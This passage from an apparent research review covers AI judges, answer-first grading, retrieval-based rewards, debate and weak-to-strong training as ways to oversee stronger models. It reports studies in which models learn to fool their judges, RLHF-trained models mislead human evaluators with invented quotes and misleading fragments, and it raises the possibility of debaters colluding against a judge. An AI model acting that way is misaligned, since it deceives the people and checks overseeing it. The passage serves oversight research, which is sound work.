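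Changing the voting rule doesn't solve this. Zhou proves that if every judge's chance of accepting an answer rises with the same kind of plausibility, then the panel's chance does too, under any rule where an extra vote to accept can't cause a rejection. Majority voting and unanimity both meet this condition. But the assumption about the judges fails when one of them knows the right answer, because that judge will reject a wrong answer however plausible it looks. Under a unanimity rule, one such judge is enough to make the panel reject it.

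The panel failed mostly because each judge missed so many errors by itself, and less because the judges missed the same errors. After training, all three accepted the same wrong answer 55% of the time, compared with the 47% expected from independent judges with the same miss rates. Shared misses mattered more in the programming test, where three judges all accepted 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected from independent judges.

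Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the panel's miss rate from 41% to 73%, and raised the miss rate of Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change.

### How many opinions a panel contains

Two studies from 2026 measured how much judges' errors overlap without any training against them. Both use a formula from survey statistics. If n judges have an average correlation r between their errors, their votes contain about as much information as

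n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

independent votes. This figure describes how precisely the panel measures an average, and it does not predict how often the majority will be right.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges would never raise that figure above 2.6.

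The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas a simulation with independent judges of the same quality predicted 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if they were independent. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the judges came from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to write out their reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.46.

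Some of this overlap comes from the data. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree, and careful judges might all reject the majority label on those items. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of newer judges overlapped more. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. A few mislabeled benchmark items may explain part of this correlation, because accurate judges would all appear wrong on those items and make few other errors. The researchers did not identify the cause.

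Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier judges raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes to 3.8, and its majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%. On eight sets of factual claims, two methods that adjust for shared errors did no better than a simple majority vote.

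The cause may not be specific to chatbots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models correlate with those of decision models, the fast choice-making models mentioned earlier. It lists shared training data, overly literal reading and unstated grading conventions among the possible causes but could not separate their effects.

Human labels can show how far to trust each judge, but a larger panel needs more labels. Seven judges that each answer yes or no can produce 128 patterns of votes, and many of these will hardly ever appear in a small labeled sample. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared learning what each full pattern means with simpler methods, such as weighting each judge separately. The simpler methods had a lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, although the difference was statistically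 clear in only 11.

### Making the judge answer first

In Zhou's experiments, requiring the judge to write its own answer first helped far more than adding judges. Qwen3-4B still had a miss rate of 71.9% when told only to solve the problem itself and reject the candidate answer if uncertain. Zhou then required it to write "My answer:" followed by its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept the candidate only if they matched. The miss rate fell to 1.2%, even though the candidate was visible throughout.

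Hiding the candidate answer until the judge had finished its own worked equally well. On the full test set, this judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones, both before and after the self-play training. Llama 3.1 8B also improved when it had to answer first, with a miss rate of 3.5%.

Zhou concludes that seeing a candidate anchors the judge, pulling it toward accepting that candidate. This fits the finding that judges often fail to use answers they can work out. But the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while in the Gemma experiments the judge that solved the problem first had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning switched on. Some of the improvement there may come from the extra room to reason, so a fair test would give both judges the same amount.

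The answer-first verdict also worked as a training reward. Zhou repeated the self-play loop with it, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The new reward stopped the model from learning to fool the judge, but the model's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly flat in such a short training run.

### What the judge's own error rate guarantees

Answering first limits misses because a judge that accepts only matching answers can accept a wrong answer only if it gave the same wrong answer itself. As long as the candidate answer doesn't influence the judge's own, the judge's miss rate can't exceed its error rate on the problems that the candidate model got wrong.

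Zhou states this condition but then uses the judge's accuracy over all problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them, which gives a ceiling of 7%. The judge may do worse on the problems the candidate model failed, since those are probably harder.

In this experiment the difference is small. The candidate model got about 80% of the problems wrong, so even if all the judge's errors fell on those problems, its error rate there would be 0.07 / 0.80, or about 9%. The difference can be very large when the candidate model is nearly as accurate as the judge. If the candidate model gets only 10% of the problems wrong and the judge still errs on 7% of all problems, the judge's error rate on the problems the candidate got wrong could be as high as 70%.

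The judge's miss rate was well below the ceiling because two wrong numbers seldom match. This helps less when models make the same mistakes, which Kim and colleagues found they often do.

Zhou also uses the ceiling as evidence of anchoring. The judge told to solve the problem itself missed 71.9% of errors, far above 7%, so Zhou concludes that the candidate answer must have influenced the judge's own. This follows only if the judge actually solved the problem and compared answers. It may instead have graded the explanation it saw without solving the problem, and the remedy would help in that case too.

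Answering first can make a judge worse when it usually gets the answer wrong. In the programming test, Qwen3-1.7B's own solutions were mostly wrong. Sketching a solution first raised the gap with 16 programs from 0.59 to 0.64, and writing a complete program first raised it to 0.66. These increases are small, and Zhou gives no margin of error for them. For Qwen3-8B, answering first cut the gap from 0.38 to 0.23. Self-reference followed a similar pattern, helping only judges that could answer enough of the questions. The ceiling doesn't apply to programs, because two correct programs can look completely different and the judge has to decide whether they are equivalent.

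### From mathematics to facts

The GSM8K experiments are an unusually favorable test of answering first. The candidate and the judge were the same model, but only the judge could reason at length, so it could solve most of the problems that the candidate got wrong. A judge often lacks this advantage with facts, because a model that can't recall who recorded a song when it answers the question probably can't recall it as a judge either.

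Suppose the model from the earlier birthday example, which gives the same wrong date 90% of the time and the right date 10% of the time, is trained through self-play. If it judges each candidate by first answering the question itself and then comparing the dates, it will accept the wrong date 90% of the time and the right date only 10% of the time. Training on these verdicts would strengthen the false belief. If the model instead guesses evenly among 365 dates, it will reject nearly every candidate, right or wrong, and learn almost nothing from the verdicts. A different model could help as the judge, but only if it knows the date.

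Zhou's one factual test, TruthfulQA, showed no inflation, but this is weak evidence that factual training is safe. The model already answered 89% of the questions truthfully, so the gap couldn't exceed about 11 points. The observed gap of −4 points is also a poor measure of how many false answers the judge accepted. By the gap formula, a judge that accepted half of them and rejected 11% of the true answers would produce the same gap. Broad training data will also include corrections of many of TruthfulQA's popular misconceptions. Less famous facts leave far more room for error. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen3-8B answers only about 20% correctly, roughly the accuracy at which self-play did the most damage on GSM8K.

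*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu, 2025) comes closer to a direct test. It compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-14B to write long factual answers. One method used the model's own P(True) scores, the probability the model gives when asked whether a claim is true. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed answers, the share of claims that were correct rose from 68.5% to 71.8%, but a measure of how many correct facts the answers contained fell from 0.61 to 0.23.

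This closed-book signal made the model say much less, rather than fill its answers with convincing falsehoods. A model can easily leave a doubtful claim out of a long answer, but a mathematics problem requires a final answer. The training method also differed from Zhou's, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The researchers' own method uses search only before training. They had the original model answer each question eight times, split the answers into claims and checked those claims against Wikipedia. They turned the confirmed claims into a checklist for each question, and used both the confirmed and refuted claims to train a small model to estimate whether a claim is true. The reward combined an answer's coverage of the checklist with the small model's estimates. On LongFact, 70.4% of the trained model's claims were correct, and the measure of correct facts rose to 0.78.

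This reward is a closed-book judge during training, but it has already learned from evidence where the candidate model tends to go wrong. It is limited to what the model knows, because every item on the checklist is something the original model said at least once in eight attempts. Li and colleagues accept this limit and describe the aim as honest expression of what the model already knows.

### Rewards that look things up

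*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compares three rewards for training Qwen3-8B, two of which use retrieved pages. The first is a rating of a response's overall quality, from 0 to 10, by a judge without retrieved evidence. The second, VeriScore, is a method related to SAFE that splits a response into claims and measures the share supported by retrieved pages. The third is 1 point if another model, Qwen3-32B, finds no contradiction between the response and the retrieved pages, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the results in percent.

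| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Win rate for general quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Quality judge, no retrieval | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| No contradiction found | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

Training on the quality judge's ratings made long answers slightly less accurate, while training on either reward that used retrieval made them much more accurate. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the quality judge graded overall quality, not just accuracy. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 points. A closed-book judge told to look only for false claims might have done better.

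In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that even the best models are unreliable judges of long factual answers, so they base their reward on search. When they rewarded only the share of supported claims, Llama 3.1 8B's precision rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a bonus for more supported facts raised precision to 74.5%, but the judge then preferred the trained model's answers only 36.9% of the time.

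In an early experiment, the model gave true statements that didn't answer the question. Asked about Leon Wildes, it said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers fixed this by adding a reward for answers that a judge preferred to the original model's. Precision was then 68.1%, and the judge preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time. This closed-book judge had an easier task than checking facts, since it mainly assessed whether the answer was relevant and helpful. All the accuracy figures come from automatic checks, with no human validation.

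The all-or-nothing reward has a similar weakness, because a response that makes no claims contains no contradictions and so gets the full reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model drifted toward short, uninformative answers unless they added a strong enough penalty for moving away from its original behavior.

Even an answer key doesn't prevent this kind of failure if the judge is weak, because the judge can still fail to compare the answer with the key. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to reward answers to GSM8K problems. The judge had the true answer to each problem, but its scores climbed sharply while the model's accuracy peaked early. Limiting how training could change the model prevented most of the damage.

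Using retrieval in the reward also doesn't seem to teach a model many new facts. With the all-or-nothing reward, Qwen3-8B learned to decline 55% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was 20.6%, almost the same as the 20.2% before training. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct ones stayed close to 9, so the model had mostly learned which claims to leave out.

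## Weaker judges assessing stronger models

In Zhou's self-play experiments, one model both wrote the answers and judged them. But when a company builds its best model yet, every available judge may know less than the model under test. A correct reference answer or search helps a weaker judge, though many questions have no reference answer and no web page that settles them. A weaker judge might still help measure the new model's average accuracy if experts check a small part of the judge's work. It might also judge individual answers better after strong models have argued about them.

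### Correcting a judge with a few true labels

A company that wants to know how often a new model is right can have an AI judge grade 100,000 answers cheaply and pay experts to grade 1,000 of them. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) work out how much expert labeling the judge can save.

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. In every 100 answers, the judge accepts 64 of the 80 right ones and 4 of the 20 wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 80% of the time, but it accepts only 68 answers in total, so it estimates the model's accuracy at 68%, which is 12 points too low.

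The experts' labels can correct this. Let t be the share of the labeled answers that are right, j the share of those same answers that the judge accepts, and J the share of all the answers that it accepts. The corrected estimate is

t + λ · (J − j),

where λ is a weight. If 79% of the labeled answers are right and the judge accepts 67% of them, but it accepts 68% of all answers, then the labeled sample was probably a little harder than average. With λ = 1, the estimate moves up from 79% to 80%. The judge's bias drops out because it affects J and j equally.

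A judge's verdicts also add noise. With λ = 1, the judge in this example would make the estimate less precise than the experts' labels alone. The best weight is about 0.44, which gives an estimate of 79.4%. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the best weight reduces the number of labels needed for a given precision by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Here ρ² is about 0.265, so 735 labels give the same precision as 1,000 would without the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method (one that is right on average) can do better with the same labels and verdicts.

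### Why the saving stops at half

Their main theorem covers a judge that agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. For such a judge, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. A company that would need 1,000 labels without the judge therefore still needs at least 500 with it, however many answers the judge grades.

A short argument shows why:

1. The judge agrees with the truth when it accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The model's right answers are the ones the judge accepts plus the ones it wrongly rejects. If agreement is no higher than the model's accuracy, the judge must reject at least as many right answers as wrong ones, so at most half of the answers it rejects are wrong.
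2. Because agreement is at least 50%, at most half of the answers it accepts are wrong too.
3. If a share x of a group of answers is wrong, the variance of the true labels in that group is x(1 − x), which is at least x/2 when x is no more than a half. Averaged over the accepted and rejected answers, the variance that remains once the verdict is known is at least w/2, where w is the share of all answers that are wrong.
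4. Before the verdict, the variance was w(1 − w), which is less than w. The verdict has therefore removed less than half of it, and ρ² is the fraction removed.

The same steps give a stricter limit for a model that is far from perfect. At 80% accuracy, the variance is 0.16 and at least 0.10 remains, so the company needs at least 625 labels. At 99% accuracy, the minimum is 505.

A judge that often agrees with the true labels doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels needed. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts a random 90% of its answers, the judge's verdicts match the true labels 82% of the time and have no overall bias. But they carry no information about which answers are right, so the company still needs all 1,000 labels.

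Uncorrected verdicts can also put models in the wrong order. For example, a judge might be right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions. One new model is right on those questions and another 5% of the set, for a true accuracy of 85%, and a second is right on those and another 10%, for 90%. The judge marks any answer that differs from its own as wrong, so it scores the first model at 95% and the second at 90%. In a test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B was 79% accurate and ranked ten leading models of 2024 in an order far from the true one.

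### Savings in practice, and ways around the limit

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible reduction in the number of labels needed on MMLU and MT-Bench. It was less than half in every case but one, in which leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far less than half. Earlier studies of such corrections rarely found a gain equivalent to having more than 50% extra labels. A 50% gain would reduce the number of labels needed from 1,000 to about 667.

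A newer judge doesn't necessarily save more labels. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the solar-cell answers without an answer key. By the formula above, its verdicts would save only about 31% of the labels needed to estimate the share of right answers, even though a far weaker model wrote the answers.

The theorem assumes that the experts grade a random sample, that each answer is either right or wrong, and that the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict. Letting the judge give probabilities helps somewhat, but when the judge is weaker than the model, the correction method above still has a similar limit of saving half the labels. Better judges can save more. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the labels needed from 1,000 to 250, so the savings can be large for tasks that are much easier to check than to do.

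Information about the judge's error rates might also help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate and lets them vary between kinds of output. The theorem doesn't cover a method that starts with reliable limits on those rates, but someone has to establish the limits, and a judge's error rates on an older model may not hold for a new one.

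The judge in the example is more useful for finding particular errors than for estimating a model's average accuracy. In every 100 answers, it rejects 16 of the 20 wrong ones and 16 of the 80 right ones. Experts who rechecked only those 32 answers would find 80% of the errors with about a third of the work of checking all 100. But by the first step of the argument, any judge that meets the theorem's condition is wrong in at least half of its rejections.

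### Debate and consultancy

A weak judge assessing a single answer might do better if stronger models explained the case to it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Each system has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge might reach a correct verdict it couldn't have reached alone. This approach, called debate, is a form of scalable oversight, the general name for methods that help people or weaker models supervise stronger ones.

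*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with direct judging and consultancy on nine sets of two-answer questions. In direct judging, the judge chose an answer on its own. In consultancy, one strong model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and replied to the judge's questions. In debate, two copies of the strong model argued for opposite answers over three rounds.

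Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued the cases. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models, all of them now long out of date. On three sets of questions, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. They could quote it, and a program marked each quote as verified if the words really appeared there. Five closed-book sets had no text, only the question and the two answers. (The ninth set combined text and images.)

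Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on both the hidden-text and the closed-book questions. The comparison with direct judging was less favorable to debate. The paper plots most of its accuracies as charts, so the table shows how debate compared with direct judging by the same judge.

| Judge | Hidden text | Closed-book |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
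| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges here, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Debate clearly helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on questions with a hidden text, but helped them little or not at all on questions without one. On the hidden-text questions, every judge did best when it read the text itself.

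Consultancy looks especially bad in this test because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the strong model argued for the answer it believed, which was right for 84% of the closed-book questions. A judge that always agreed with this consultant would score 84% and catch none of its errors. The real judges came close to this, since the consultant convinced them about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debate, they caught many more of the strong model's wrong choices but also rejected some of its right ones.

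A stronger consultant may make a judge less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which this happened because judges agreed more often with stronger consultants.

### Why quotes help more than argument

A verified quote gives the judge new evidence that it can trust without knowing anything about the subject, but a debater's factual claim doesn't. If one debater says that Mary Kenneth Keller was the first woman to receive a PhD in computer science and the other says it was Barbara Liskov, a judge that doesn't know the answer can only go by which claim sounds more convincing. The debater who makes the false claim faces no penalty, whereas a program detects a false quote immediately.

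Kenton and colleagues mention evidence for this from an earlier debate study. Judges in that study who saw only the verified quotes did better than judges who saw both the quotes and the arguments. The advantage of debate there may have come mostly from retrieving evidence, and little from the debaters' criticism of each other.

The researchers read 24 closed-book debates in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic problems, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. The other 12 used questions from TruthfulQA. In six of those, the dishonest debater exploited an ambiguous question, and in only one was the judge unable to decide without outside information. That count probably understates the problem for rarer facts, because this judge was as strong as the debaters and TruthfulQA covers well-known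 misconceptions.

Real quotes can also mislead if a debater leaves out the passage that matters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier consultancies between people, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent in a debate can supply the missing passage, which a lone consultant has no reason to do.

### People with the text but little time

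Even a judge that has the source may fail if the model has learned to please judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. They used small models of about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and to solve programming problems.

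For the reading task, they tried one reward that imitated people's verdicts on similar answers and another that imitated general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests, because people checking programs also tend to write simple tests. Real people then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes per reading question, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes per program.

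| Task and reward | Change in approval | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. The researchers calculated the miss rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. People put in about as much effort as before, or slightly more.

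After training, the models defended wrong answers more skillfully. One answer to a reading question included invented quotes full of economic statistics, and the statistics convinced the evaluator. The trained models also contradicted themselves less often and picked misleading fragments from the real passage. Their incorrect programs became harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, correctness improved and the model's errors misled people far less often. The harm seems to come from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning in general. This harm resembles the inflation Zhou later found with self-play, except that the misled judges here were people who had taken no part in the training.

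These people lacked time more than knowledge, since the passage contained the answer. The experiment shows that access to a source protects a judge only as far as the judge can check it. Wen and colleagues tested only two kinds of task and only short deadlines, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have caught with an hour per question.

### Newer tests of debate

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate with people judging factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between AI systems, and fell by about one percentage point after consultancy. AI judges given human personas reached 78.5% accuracy with debate.

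*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) took its topics from little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft and the safety of "mirror life". Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides with no source text to quote. The table shows how often each judge picked the true statement of two. The AI judges in the table had no special instructions about what to believe.

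| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was Gemma's loss. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges probably knew most of these facts already, so debate had little to teach them, and a good argument for the false statement could mislead them.

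The result for people is weaker than it looks. Roughly half the participants held a false belief about the general topic, which is partly why the group began below the 50% expected from guessing. If reading a debate had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to 50%, and that rise would be more than half of the gain. But consultancy left people at 48.8%, so debate probably helped somewhat.

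People can't have gained from checking quotes, because there were none. They may have found the true side easier to believe because it was more detailed or consistent. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that every model they tested was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer. But developers train these models to be honest, which may make them worse at arguing for falsehoods. A model trained to win debates might not have this weakness.

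Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use programming and logic problems to identify conditions under which debate helps. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed. Compared with consultancy, adding the critic raised the judge's macro F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong model and judge, and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, the judge's miss rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while its false-alarm rate hardly changed.

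The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two failures, the critic was about as good as the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without testing them. With only five pairings, this explanation is plausible but not established. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument did not improve accuracy.

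A closed-book judge can often meet the second condition in programming, because it can work through a counterexample that the critic supplies. When the judge doesn't know the relevant fact, it has nothing to check the critic's claim against and can only choose whether to believe it. A judge that always believed the critic would be no better than the critic alone.

Debate can also replace the closed-book reward in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. When the same model also acted as a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic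 closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems alone and could follow the steps of the others, so the result is good evidence for debate about reasoning. It is much weaker evidence for debate about facts that the judge has never learned.

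### Training a strong model on weak labels

A weak judge's labels might also produce a good model even if many of them are wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this possibility at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model, the teacher, on true labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels. They called it weak-to-strong generalization when the student did better than its teacher.

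They measured it by the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on true labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2. It recovered only around 10% when predicting which chatbot responses people prefer. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher, raised the median recovery on the language tasks to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and strongest student.

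The hope depends on the student already having the relevant knowledge, so that the teacher's labels only have to specify the task. If the task is to mark claims as true or false, a student that knows who voiced the cartoon character only needs to learn to use that knowledge when marking claims.

Whether a capable student can become more accurate than its teacher depends on what kind of errors the teacher makes. If the teacher mislabels 20% of claims at random, nothing about a claim predicts whether its label is wrong. The rule that fits the labels best is still to label every claim correctly, and the student can learn it. But suppose the teacher labels most claims correctly and accepts every claim about voice actors, because it knows nothing about them. A rule that includes this exception fits the labels better than one that labels every claim correctly. A capable student can learn the exception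 too, and training on more labels from the same teacher only reinforces it.

Most of a closed-book judge's errors are of this second kind. The judge tends to accept plausible claims on subjects it doesn't know, and it repeats popular false beliefs. Its labels on those claims all bias the student in the same wrong direction, and those are the claims on which the student's extra knowledge would have been useful.

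Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their teacher more often than the teacher was right, so the students must have learned some of its mistakes. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, the student's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the teacher's labels more closely. Stopping training at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires true labels.

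Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, possibly because a large model has trouble imitating a small model's particular mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to human teachers, since future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. The students had also learned from human text that covered these tasks at a human level, which may have made their knowledge unusually easy to bring out.

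Later theory mostly agrees that a biased teacher is the hard case. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its model, training on biased weak labels doesn't lead to the truth even with unlimited data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows that a student can beat its teacher under certain assumptions, but that the teacher's quality still limits how good the student can be.

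Two proposed remedies select the better training examples. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) trains the student a second time on the examples where it is most confident. *Trust Functions* (2026) aims to learn when to trust the teacher's labels. For facts, the first remedy could work if the student is confident mainly when it is right, though retraining would also reinforce any false beliefs it holds confidently. The second needs some sign of which claims the teacher can label correctly. Such a sign may exist, since Kadavath and colleagues' early models could partly predict which trivia questions they would get right.

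### Will checking stay easier than answering?

Supporters of debate expect a weak judge to be able to assess stronger models because checking an answer usually takes less ability than producing one. A long proof or program can be hard to write, but a critic can point to the one line where it fails, so the judge has to check only that line. Theoretical work on debate uses this idea to show that a limited judge could supervise very complex tasks, provided that both debaters play well. A liar also has to keep a whole story consistent, because an honest opponent can expose it by finding a single contradiction.

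Some evidence supports using weaker judges to assess stronger models. A critic helped the judge in mathematics, programming and logic, and models argue better for true answers than for false ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) ran debates on TruthfulQA and found that more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. That would make it worthwhile to build strong models specifically for judging. However, the experiment assumed that the debaters opposed each other, and two advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

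Those who expect the knowledge gap to persist can reply that an isolated fact has no faulty line to point to. A debate about a stranger's birthday ends with two dates, and no amount of cross-examination makes one of them easier to check. Nor is a lie always harder to defend. Carro and colleagues set up panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, telling some to believe a true account of the topic and others a false one. When the panels discussed a debate, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. (The difference could be due to chance, and it was reversed in panels of different models.)

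The second view seems right about facts the judge has never learned, but those are only some of the facts it can't recall. Gekhman and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues found that models can recognize many facts they can't recall. If a debater states such a fact, the judge may not need any more help, even a quote. For rarer facts, the stronger model would have to produce a source the judge can verify, which it can't do if the fact exists only in its weights.

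An experiment could separate these cases by first sorting facts into those the judge can recall, those it can only recognize, and those it can neither recall nor recognize. Debates on each group, with and without verified quotes, would then show how much of the gap can close through argument alone. The debaters would need to be trained to win, because an honest model defends a false answer weakly, which makes the judge's task too easy.
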